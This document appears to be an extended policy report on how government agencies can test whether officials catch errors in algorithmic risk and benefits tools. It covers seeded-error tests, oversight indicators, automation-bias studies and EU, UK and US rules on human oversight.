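*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested how risk scores affect decisions in an online experiment with 2,140 Americans who were not experts. Some participants decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. A score could change how risky people thought a case was, or how much that risk affected their decision. To separate these two effects, Green and Chen compared people who believed the risk was the same but differed in whether they had seen a score.

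The scores made participants' predictions of risk more accurate, but also changed how participants used those predictions to make decisions. In the bail cases, participants' likelihood of detaining a defendant rose more steeply with their own estimate of the risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, participants became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3% less aid.

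Laypeople in an online study may not behave like officials who make these decisions every day. Green and Chen argue that the finding could still apply to officials, since judges show many of the same biases. They cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a rich one. The experiment couldn't show whether the judges had changed their estimates of the risk or how much weight they gave to it.

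A tool may make judges less willing to accept risk, which complicates every trial that counts errors. Such a tool would reduce false negatives but increase false positives. An agency that bought it would shift the balance from liberty toward safety, even though no legislature had chosen to do so.

### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

In Dane County, the tool alone did worse than the judge, while in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the tool did better than about 90% of judges. Both results can be right, mainly because the studies measured different things.

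The Dane County analysis judged the tool at its own cutoff, which was harsher than the judge's. The mid-Atlantic study asked how well the tool would have done if it had released as many people as the judge. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 people would be rearrested if released:

| | Released | Released and rearrested | Needlessly given cash bail or detained | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
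| Judge | 750 | 120 | 170 | 290 |
| Tool at its own cutoff | 600 | 60 | 260 | 320 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 750 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

At its own cutoff, the tool makes more errors than the judge because it would hold 150 more people. If the cutoff is set to release as many people as the judge does, the tool makes fewer errors because it ranks people by risk better. An agency with such a tool should consider changing the cutoff before abandoning the scores.

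The tools, hearings and outcome measures also differed. The mid-Atlantic city used its own tool, and its judges rarely heard from a prosecutor. The study there counted missed court dates as well as new arrests, and treated anyone who couldn't pay bail as detained. About one in ten of the city's judges outperformed the tool, and Dane County's commissioner may have been as good as those judges.

Only the Dane County trial compared decisions made with and without the tool's advice, and it did so for essentially one judge.

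### How a trial can mislead

A trial can underestimate the tool's effect when the same judge decides cases with and without it. After seeing hundreds of printouts, Dane County's commissioner may have learned which facts produce a high score and looked for them when the printout was missing, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might also ignore a recommendation available in only half of cases.

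Raji and Liu describe three ways in which a judge's response to a tool could depend on the design of the trial:

- A judge may rely on the tool more if she sees it more often. Suppose she starts to follow it only after seeing it in more than 60% of her cases. A trial that shows it in half would find no effect, but she would follow it every time once the court used it for everyone.
- She may have limited capacity to act on warnings. If the tool labels too many people high-risk, she will start to ignore the label.
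- She may lose trust in the tool as she sees it make mistakes, so a trial of an inaccurate early version could underestimate the effect of a better one.

These are only models of how judges might behave. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the Dane County data that found no sign of one case affecting the next, and they used only first arrests to reduce that risk. Grimon and Mills also looked for such effects by checking whether children in the group without the score did better or worse on days when the team saw more scores. They found no clear effect, but their margins of error were wide.

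A stronger design randomises both judges and cases. A court with 30 judges could randomly assign ten to see the tool in every case, ten to see it in a random half of their cases and ten never to see it. The judges who never see the tool would decide their cases without having learned anything from it, and comparing the other two groups would show whether more exposure changes how judges respond. This design needs many more judges, each with a similar mix of cases. A small agency can't do it alone but could join with others that use the same tool.

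If an agency randomises each report, a family reported three times will probably have some decisions made with the tool and some without, so a later injury to a child can't be attributed to either. Grimon and Mills avoided this by randomising mothers, so that a family usually stayed in the same group for the whole trial. Even so, because some families' structure changed, teams could see the score for 80 children who were supposed to be in the group without it. Utah's judges likewise saw the tool for either all of a defendant's arrests or none.

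Before the trial, the agency has to decide how large an improvement would matter and whether the trial can detect one that size. Finding an effect of one percentage point may take tens of thousands of cases. If the agency has only 2,000, it should report the range of effects that the trial can't rule out, because "no significant difference" could mean that the tool is useless, mildly helpful or mildly harmful.

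## Testing whether decision-makers catch the tool's mistakes

A trial can show that a tool improves decisions on average, but not what officials do when one of its recommendations is wrong. An agency can test this by giving officials recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong and recording how they respond. The test requires files with a reliable answer, such as closed claims that two experts have reassessed blind and decided the same way.

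### Deciding before and after the advice

In one version of the test, the official reads the file and records a decision, then sees the tool's recommendation and decides again. The method appears in von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, which sorts cases by whether the first decision and the advice were right. In this invented example, officials decide 200 yes-or-no claims:

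| First decision | Recommendation | Cases | Second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 130 | No change |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched to the right answer in 28, kept the wrong one in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Kept the right answer in 12, switched to the wrong one in 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | No change |

Two rates measure how well the officials used the advice. Relative AI-reliance is how often they switched to correct advice after starting wrong, which they did in 28 of 40 cases (70%). Relative self-reliance is how often they kept a correct judgment when the advice was wrong, which they did in 12 of 20 cases (60%). Someone who always knew when to listen to the tool would score 100% on both.

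In the other 140 cases, the official and the tool had reached the same answer separately, so nobody can tell whether the official would have relied on the tool or kept to her own view if they had disagreed. These cases still count towards the agreement rate. The final decision matched the recommendation in 176 of the 200 cases (88%), but officials had changed their minds in only 36 of those.

The agency can't choose how many useful cases it gets, because that depends on the officials' first answers. With only 20 cases in which they started right and the tool was wrong, the 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The procedure may also overstate how well officials catch mistakes at work, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. In the test, they have to think about the case and decide before they see the recommendation.

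### Planting known errors

In a seeded-case test, the agency places cases with known answers among the ordinary work, attaches wrong recommendations to some of them and counts how many of those recommendations officials reject. Officials see the recommendations when they normally would. The computer fault that gave Allegheny County's call workers wrong scores was an accidental test of this kind.

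Suppose an agency plants 250 test cases, 50 with wrong recommendations and 200 with correct ones. Officials reject 30 of the wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 60%, and 10 of the correct ones, or 5%. The margin of error for the catch rate is about 14 points, so the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. The margin for the 5% is about 3 points. Both margins would be wider if the agency had repeated the same few mistakes. For example, if fifty officials all review a case with the same misread date of birth, the test measures only how well people spot that one mistake.

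The agency needs both rates because either is easy to improve alone. An official who rejects everything catches every error, and one who accepts everything never rejects a correct recommendation. Their combined effect depends on how often the tool is wrong. Per 1,000 ordinary yes-or-no cases, it would be:

| | Tool right in 90% of cases | Tool right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught (60%) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 50 |
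| Correct recommendations rejected (5%) | 45 of 900 | about 48 of 950 |
| Change in correct decisions | +15 | about −18 |
| **Final accuracy** | **91.5%** | **about 93%** |

The same officials' checking reduces total errors with the less accurate tool but increases them with the more accurate one. It makes no difference to the total when the tool is wrong in about 7.7% of cases. This calculation gives every error the same weight. If the tool's mistakes send people to jail and the officials' mistakes only delay a payment, checking could be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy.

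The 3-point margin on the 5% rate of rejecting correct recommendations also affects whether officials' checking appears to help. If the true rate is 2%, officials using the less accurate tool reject 18 correct recommendations per 1,000 cases and catch 60 errors, so their checking clearly helps. If it is 8%, they reject 72 correct recommendations, more than the number of errors they catch. An agency should therefore test many more correct recommendations than wrong ones to narrow this margin.

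Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates an official's skill at telling right from wrong recommendations from her general willingness to reject them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to analyse checking tasks in tests of how well people work with AI. The standard calculation converts the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations she rejects) and the false-rejection rate (the share of correct ones she rejects) into positions on the normal curve, then subtracts the second from the first. For a catch rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, the result is 0.25 − (−1.65) = 1.9, where 0 means no skill. A more suspicious official who catches 85% of the errors but rejects 19% of the correct recommendations also scores 1.9. She is equally skilled, but with a tool that is right 90% of the time,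 she would reject about 171 correct recommendations per 1,000 cases to catch 85 errors.

A missed error isn't always a sign of over-reliance, because the official might have made the same mistake without the tool. The agency can check this by giving the same 50 files to other officials with no recommendation attached. If they decide 40 correctly, and the officials who saw the wrong recommendations decided only 30 correctly, then the recommendations caused ten of the 20 errors, and the other ten would probably have happened anyway.

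### Tests on officials and other professionals

Researchers have rarely run such tests on the people who make real decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them tested novices. Testing novices may exaggerate the problem. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contradictory information, comes from online workers or unfamiliar tasks. An online worker paid a few dollars to predict reoffending has little reason to check the tool's advice. The survey found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts do something close to their real job.

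The few experiments on officials don't suggest that they trust algorithms blindly. In a series of experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, and a later round with civil servants gave the same result. The officials may still have deferred too much to both. In an earlier round with members of the public, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

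Dutch police officers also followed the recommendations of a mock predictive policing system when these matched their own intuition, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Such officers may catch a recommendation that looks implausible to them. But if an officer and the tool share a bias, their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. Of the 609 participants, 541 came from an online platform and 68 had relevant training, including 39 professionals in fields such as criminology and social work. Each participant judged the risk of violent reoffending in 11 cases adapted from real records. Most then saw the prediction of a machine-learning version of the tool and could revise their own.

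Experts on crime and prisons revised 37% of their predictions, online participants 26% and data scientists 13%. Among the 68 people with relevant training, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the tool's predictions, so the experts' greater readiness to revise was not a sign of poor judgment. But the AUC averages over all the cases, including some the researchers chose because the tool got them wrong, so it can't show how often the tool misled people.

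The participants' first predictions also moved closer to the tool's as they worked through the cases. They seem to have learned what it would predict. In a long test, people's first decisions therefore gradually stop showing what they would have decided without the tool.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a seeded-case test. The researchers tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but don't decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, based on mistakes that auditors find in government decisions. For every question, the researchers prepared a right and a wrong chatbot suggestion. A control group of 31 saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw one for each question, and between 53% and 100% of those suggestions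 were correct.

Caseworkers got 49% of the answers right without suggestions, 57% with suggestions from the worst chatbots, and 76% with suggestions from the best. An agency that looked only at these averages would miss that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easy without help.

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by copying the chatbot. The same people can therefore rely on a tool both too much and too little, and a general instruction to trust it more, or less, would reduce one problem while making the other worse.

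Community health workers in India had a similar difficulty in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025). On fairly clear-cut questions, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones, so they caught 41% of the errors. Their signal detection score was about 0.8, compared with 1.9 in the worked example.

Training may make people more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, while 1,592 members of the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

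### Help that works only when the AI is right

Recent experiments with online participants show why a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of oversight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. These ranged from general knowledge to spotting deception. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

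This help raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The participants had improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes. A court or benefits office with the same pattern would report better decisions, but its officials would do little to protect against the tool's errors.

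A tool with a consistent bias may be particularly hard to check. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 online participants to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart using a tool. One version was trained on data with far too many dengue cases. It made participants worse at judging when to rely on the advice, whereas those using a version trained on balanced data improved with practice. The study was small and its participants had no medical role, but a risk assessment that labels too many people high-risk could cause the same problem.

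### Remedies for over-reliance

Making people decide before they see the advice is one of the better-supported remedies. In 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a risk score to online participants, 1,156 of whom predicted the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial and 732 of whom predicted loan defaults. They measured how much of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm each method closed:

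| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown from the start | 46% | 68% |
| Own prediction first, then the score | 60% | 82% |
| Score shown, then the real outcome after each case | 1% | 33% |

Deciding first also reduced racial disparities. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones, and this gap was more than 80% smaller among those who had decided first. Part of the improvement came from practice, since participants' first predictions got better as they saw more scores. But even the people who decided first couldn't tell the algorithm's good predictions from its bad ones.

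Giving participants feedback worked surprisingly badly. After learning whether a defendant had broken the terms of release, many began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. Feedback on entitlement decisions might work better, because a reviewer can point to the document or rule that the official missed, but an agency would have to test this.

Designers often favor explanations, but there is little evidence that they help. They didn't make Green and Chen's participants more accurate or affect how much the Dutch police officers trusted the recommendations. An explanation can even make a wrong answer more persuasive.

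It may be better to show decision-makers the tool's evidence without its verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, online participants checked whether sentences written by AI were accurate, with help from an AI assistant that had searched the web for evidence. When participants saw the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. Seeing only the search results and quotations helped them when the assistant's verdict was right and didn't harm them when it was wrong.

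The researchers measured this on sentences where the AI had low confidence. Even without help, people judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. With the AI judging the remaining sentences, the combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, as people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them and the assistance that included verdicts became harmful. Sending uncertain cases to people also depends on how well the tool's confidence reflects its accuracy. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from the same approach without assistance, because their model's confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

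For a benefits claim, this remedy would mean showing the processor the relevant medical records without a suggested rating. The processor would still save much of the search time, whereas officials who must decide first have to do most of the work before the tool can help. But the remedy does not protect against errors caused by records the tool misses.

Agencies can also make it easier for staff to disagree with the tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing AI-suggested labels corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. An office that lets staff accept a recommendation with one click but demands a page of reasons for an override creates the same incentive. It could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

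None of these remedies is reliable enough to adopt without a test. Among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that a remedy improved people's reliance on AI, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. An agency can randomly assign officials to two versions of the screen, plant the same errors in both, and compare how often each group catches them.

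### When staff know it is a test

People who know they are being watched may check more carefully than usual. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. An announced test is therefore likely to overstate the catch rate, and perhaps the false-rejection rate too.

A trial in Colorado may show a similar effect. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's unemployment agency to test a language model that drafts questions for claimants and employers. Staff used it on real past claims in a secure copy of the agency's systems, while a control group did the same work without it. The agency's quality team scored the results.

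Staff rated the model highly, and the questions they wrote with it were much better than those in the old files. But they were no better than the questions the control group wrote without it. The control group's questions must therefore also have been better than the old ones, perhaps because those staff knew they were in a trial or had more time. The trial included no planted errors, but an agency with this kind of setup could add them with little extra work.

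Secret tests would damage trust if staff found out, so the agency should tell them that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. It should also promise to use the results to improve the tool, the screens and the training, not to discipline individuals. With only a handful of seeded errors per person, the results would be too imprecise to justify discipline.

### Making the errors realistic

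An invented error, such as confusing two claimants with different names, may be easier to spot than a real one, such as overlooking a single line in an 800-page medical file. The best source of seeded errors is the tool's own past mistakes. When experts re-decide ordinary cases and find a wrong recommendation that an official accepted, the agency can remove the identifying details and use the case in a test. Because officials missed all of these errors, the agency should mix them with some that officials caught.

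The proportion of errors matters too. In the worked example, 20% of the 250 seeded recommendations were wrong. If officials dealt with all of those cases in a single session, they would soon learn to be suspicious. But if the agency spread them among 4,750 ordinary cases in which the tool was wrong 5% of the time, the overall error rate would rise only to just under 6%. The agency also has to keep replacing the seeded cases because, as Peh and colleagues point out, a test question no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among the people taking the test.

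The agency can compare the result of the seeded-error test with its blind re-decisions of ordinary cases. In the earlier example of 20,000 decisions, officials caught about 13% of the tool's mistakes. If the same officials caught 60% of the seeded errors, the errors were probably too easy to spot or the officials had recognised the test.

### Protecting real people

No official should receive a deliberately wrong recommendation about someone whose case is still open. If nobody corrected the error in time, that person could lose a benefit or go to jail because of a test. Tests are safest when they use closed or invented cases in a separate copy of the system that can't send letters, make payments or issue orders.

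Putting test cases in the live queue is more realistic but needs stricter controls. The cases should be about invented people, and the software should block any action on them outside the office. Staff in other departments also need to know how to recognise them. Otherwise a processor might phone a hospital for an invented patient's records, or a police officer might search for an invented victim.

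Airport security has long used a live version of this test. Software used by the US Transportation Security Administration adds pictures of fictional weapons to X-ray images of passengers' real bags, then immediately notifies the screener that the weapon was a test, so that a false alarm doesn't harm the passenger. This would be much harder to do at a bail hearing, where the defendant is in the room and the decision takes effect at once, so courts should test judges on closed files.

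Reviewing 250 seeded cases at 30 minutes each would also take 125 hours of staff time, which could delay real claims unless the agency plans for it. The agency must also keep the seeded cases out of its published statistics and any data it uses to retrain the tool, which might otherwise learn from the planted mistakes.

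## Choosing and reporting better indicators

An agency that audits decisions, runs trials and plants test errors will collect more figures than its managers or the public can follow. Seven indicators cover most of what they need to know: whether decisions are right, whether officials catch the tool's mistakes, and whether anyone corrects the errors that get through.

| Indicator | Formula | Data needed | Cost | How people can game it |
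|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate, by group and type of error | Wrong decisions ÷ decisions in a random sample | Blind re-decisions by two experts, with the claimant's group and the direction of each error | High: about 1,600 expert hours for 400 files | Count only undeniable errors, or drop disputed files |
| Overrides that were right | Right overrides ÷ overrides checked | An override log and extra re-decisions | Medium | Change the tool's inputs instead of overriding it |
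| Accepted recommendations that were wrong | Wrong acceptances ÷ acceptances checked | The same audit, with a record of what the tool displayed | Low once the audit exists | The same tricks as for the audit |
| Influence | Agreement with the recommendation visible − agreement with it hidden | A random set of cases that officials decide without the recommendation | Medium: those cases take longer | Let officials find out what the tool recommended |
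| Catch rate on seeded cases | Wrong recommendations rejected ÷ wrong recommendations planted, alongside the share of correct ones rejected | Closed files with known answers | Medium: 125 staff hours for 250 cases | Plant obvious errors, or warn staff |
| Reach of appeals | Wrong adverse decisions corrected on appeal ÷ all wrong adverse decisions | Appeal results and the audit | Low once the audit exists | Miss errors in the audit, which makes appeals seem to catch more of them |
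| Time to find and correct errors | Days from a wrong decision to the first evidence of it, and from then to its correction | Dates for every known error, including uncorrected ones | Low | Leave out open cases, or start the clock late |

The audit's cost is based on each expert spending two hours on a file. A court can't audit bail decisions this way, but it can compare strict and lenient judges and publish a range of possible error rates. It can also add factual mistakes to closed files, such as a false record that the defendant missed a hearing.

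Regulators have already proposed parts of this set. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests counting overrides as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests regularly giving officials a case to decide without the algorithm, and "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives them misleading outputs to see whether they object. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, discusses external audits and representative samples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and may leave people outside the sample with no remedy.

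The reach of appeals, the time to correct errors and the separate error rate for accepted recommendations are inferred from cases such as Robodebt and the veterans' audits, and aren't established measures. No official standard prescribes this set of seven indicators.

### An agency whose dashboard improves

Suppose a benefits agency decides 20,000 yes-or-no claims a year with a tool's recommendation on the screen, and another 1,000, chosen at random, with it hidden. In January of the second year, managers raise the number of claims each official has to finish. A new screen lets officials accept a recommendation with one click but demands a page of reasons for an override. The agency also shortens its denial letters, which no longer list the evidence. The dashboard looks excellent:

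| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 98% |
| Appeals | 600 | 420 |
| Average time to a decision | 24 days | 15 days |

In fact, officials have largely stopped checking. The tool has always tended to overlook translated doctors' letters. In the first year officials often noticed, because they read the files, but in the second they rarely do. The seven indicators would have shown this at different times:

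| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 | When the agency would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded cases | 31 of 50 (62%) | 8 of 50 (16%) | End of February |
| Influence | 8 points | 16 points | Early April |
| Time to find and correct errors | Typically 90 days | One fault open for six months | From April, as the delay grows |
| Accepted recommendations that were wrong | 5% | 11% | End of September |
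| Overrides that were right | 75% | 50% | End of September |
| Audited error rate | 7% | 12% | End of September |
| Error rate among denials | 12% | 24% | End of September |
| Error rate for claimants with translated documents | 8% | 24% | November, after extra sampling |
| Reach of appeals | 40% | 15% | December |

The seeded test gives the first warning because the agency already knows the answers. The rise in influence shows that officials are following the tool more closely, but it does not show that this is harmful.

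In March, staff learn from a successful appeal that the tool missed a translated letter. They correct that claim but don't look for others like it. A monthly list of known faults would show how long this one has gone unfixed.

The audit takes longest because experts must re-decide 400 claims from the first half of the year. The increase from 7% to 12% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it is probably real. With 200 files in each audit, the margin would have been about 6 points, so the increase could have been due to chance.

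The audit also shows what went wrong. The tool made 2,400 wrong recommendations in each year. Officials overrode 1,500 of them in the first year but only 200 in the second, so the number they accepted rose from 900 to 2,200. Restoring the checks, starting with changes to the workload and the one-click screen, would help more than replacing the tool with a slightly better one.

Wrong denials rose from 700 in the first year to 1,700 in the second, while the number corrected on appeal fell from 280 to 255. Total appeals also fell, which had looked like progress. If the agency had restored proper checking at the end of February instead of the end of September, it would have avoided about 580 wrong decisions.

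### What to publish with each figure

An agency should report each percentage with the number of cases behind it, its margin of error and the period it covers, so that outsiders can judge it. It should also state which version of the tool it tested, because small changes in the setup can change individual results. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic with eight slightly different setups. Accuracy was always between 68% and 70%, but 24% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. A benefits tool that behaved the same way could keep the same error rate after an update but make mistakes about different people.

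Yorke proposes a short record of what the evaluators tested, which cases they left out, who is responsible for the assessment and which results should trigger action. The record should also list anything nobody tested. Yorke has not tested whether such a record improves scrutiny, but without one, readers can easily mistake a missing test for a good result.

### A minimum version for a small agency

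An office with three officials and 1,500 claims a year can't afford the full set. It could start with four tasks:

1. Have an expert from another agency re-decide 100 random claims a year without seeing the recommendation or the first decision, and get a second opinion wherever the expert and the official disagree. This takes roughly 230 hours.
2. Give each official the same 30 closed files once a year, ten of them with wrong recommendations, which takes about 45 hours in total.
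3. Read every override and every successful appeal, and note what went wrong.
4. Keep a dated list of known faults until someone has checked all the affected claims.

At an error rate of 10%, 100 files give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the office will notice only large changes from year to year. Combining three years reduces the margin to about 3.4 points. The seeded test will show only whether officials catch most or hardly any of its ten mistakes. Getting a second opinion only when the expert and the official disagree saves money but misses errors they share.

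The office could share experts and test files with neighbouring agencies that use the same tool. It should be careful about replacing the experts with another AI model. In Yorke's experiment, all eight setups gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but the eight setups used the same model, so their answers weren't independent.

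### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

Few agencies have to publish anything like these figures. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but most don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain AI tools in policing, courts and public benefits. Public authorities that already use such a tool may have until 2 August 2030 under the transitional rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

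Until then, agencies have fewer duties under the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they must support their staff's understanding of AI, and that regulators have had enforcement powers since August 2026. Agencies must also avoid practices the Act bans, such as predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Neither duty requires an agency to measure how well its officials catch errors.

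The postponed duties fall on two groups. Providers, who develop a system, will have to test it against measures and thresholds they set in advance, state its accuracy in the instructions, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Deployers, such as a police force that uses the system, will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it poses certain risks. Many public bodies will also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. An agency that builds its own tool may be both provider and deployer.

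These provisions don't set a minimum catch rate or require seeded tests. Yorke found that 37 UK and EU documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and pass marks to providers and public bodies. A regulator could still decide that an agency can't call its oversight effective without evidence. Technical standards may eventually define what evidence is enough, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

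The Act may not cover the simplest points-based tools, because its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, though data-protection law does not exclude such software.

### European and British data-protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, and a parallel law covers the police. The restriction therefore applies only if no person was meaningfully involved. European guidelines, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority cites, say human oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

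According to the Dutch draft, a decision may still count as solely automated if the official has no room to consider facts beyond the algorithm's data. For example, an address field may be empty because the person's address is secret for her protection, and an algorithm could treat the gap as suspicious. Other factors in the draft are how much time officials have, how often they override the algorithm and whether doing so harms them. The Dutch government announced the finished guidelines in *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025). They help organisations interpret the law but don't make seeded tests compulsory.

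The Dutch Data Protection Authority has been firmer about discrimination. In a letter to the Dutch tax administration, it said that automated risk selection without a specific law is acceptable only under conditions that include investigating and addressing the risk of discrimination beforehand, then checking periodically whether discrimination still occurs. These checks require measurement by group, but they test the results of the selection rather than an official's ability to spot mistakes.

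Since 5 February 2026, Britain's version of the GDPR has allowed more fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards, as Erskine-Fox describes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. For the police and other law-enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act, treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the decision, but the definition does not include a test of whether the person involved catches errors.

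The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The closest British guidance to a seeded test is a government testing framework that Yorke examined. It recommends checking whether override mechanisms work and whether non-technical users can spot false, biased or irrelevant outputs. Its example of a pass mark is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The framework isn't binding, and 80% could be far too low for decisions about someone's liberty or income.

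### US federal rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which required US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards, train and assess the people who operate it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency could use a seeded test to assess its operators, but the memorandum didn't set a catch rate or require a particular method.

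The memorandum covers federal bodies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs. It doesn't bind county courts or child-protection hotlines, which make many of the decisions that American risk assessments inform. Any duty on them to measure has to come from state law, local rules or the contract with the tool's supplier.

### Green's case against untested oversight

Legal scholars usually defend these rules by arguing that a person in the process protects the public from a faulty algorithm. Ben Green, who ran the online experiments on risk scores with Chen, argues that this is mostly an assumption. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment. Canada, for instance, required a human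 to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Washington State allowed some uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions received "meaningful human review".

Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that such oversight works. Where they discussed research, they usually expressed doubts, particularly about people relying too much on algorithms. He concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what the policies require.

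Lawmakers who believe that a human reviewer makes a tool safe may allow tools they would otherwise reject. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved it, even though they chose the tool and set the official's workload.

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, the agency has to justify in writing why the tool suits the decision, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. Adding a reviewer is not enough to justify a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. Second, the agency publishes the justification and can't use the tool until it has passed a public, democratic review. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether or to let them decide alone.

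### The case for keeping human review and measuring it

Green reasonably demands evidence, but his conclusion about what people can do is too general. Dane County's commissioner, Allegheny County's call workers and the processors of veterans' claims all avoided or corrected some of their tools' errors. These cases show that the quality of oversight depends on the task, the information available and the people involved, although none shows that officials catch most mistakes.

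Evidence from outside government also supports Green. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An agency can't assume that its own staff would do better.

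The invented benefits agency shows a weakness in relying on approval before use. In its first year, officials caught 62% of the seeded errors, which the agency could have presented as good evidence. A year later, the same officials using the same tool caught 16%. Approval should therefore expire after a set period, and the agency should have to repeat the tests after any major change to the tool, the screen or the workload.

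Evidence before use is also limited because officials have no experience with the tool yet. An agency could first test officials using the tool on closed files, then introduce it in a random half of cases and compare the results. Public approval could cover this trial and set the conditions for wider use. This approach would be slower than just buying the tool, but much safer than discovering a problem after thousands of decisions.

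If the tests show that officials catch few errors, the agency has to decide whether better screens, more time or different information could help. EDPS suggests that where officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The agency then shouldn't count an official's signature as protection against errors, and it should stop using the system for those decisions if the system's own error rate is unacceptable.

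### When an indicator becomes a target

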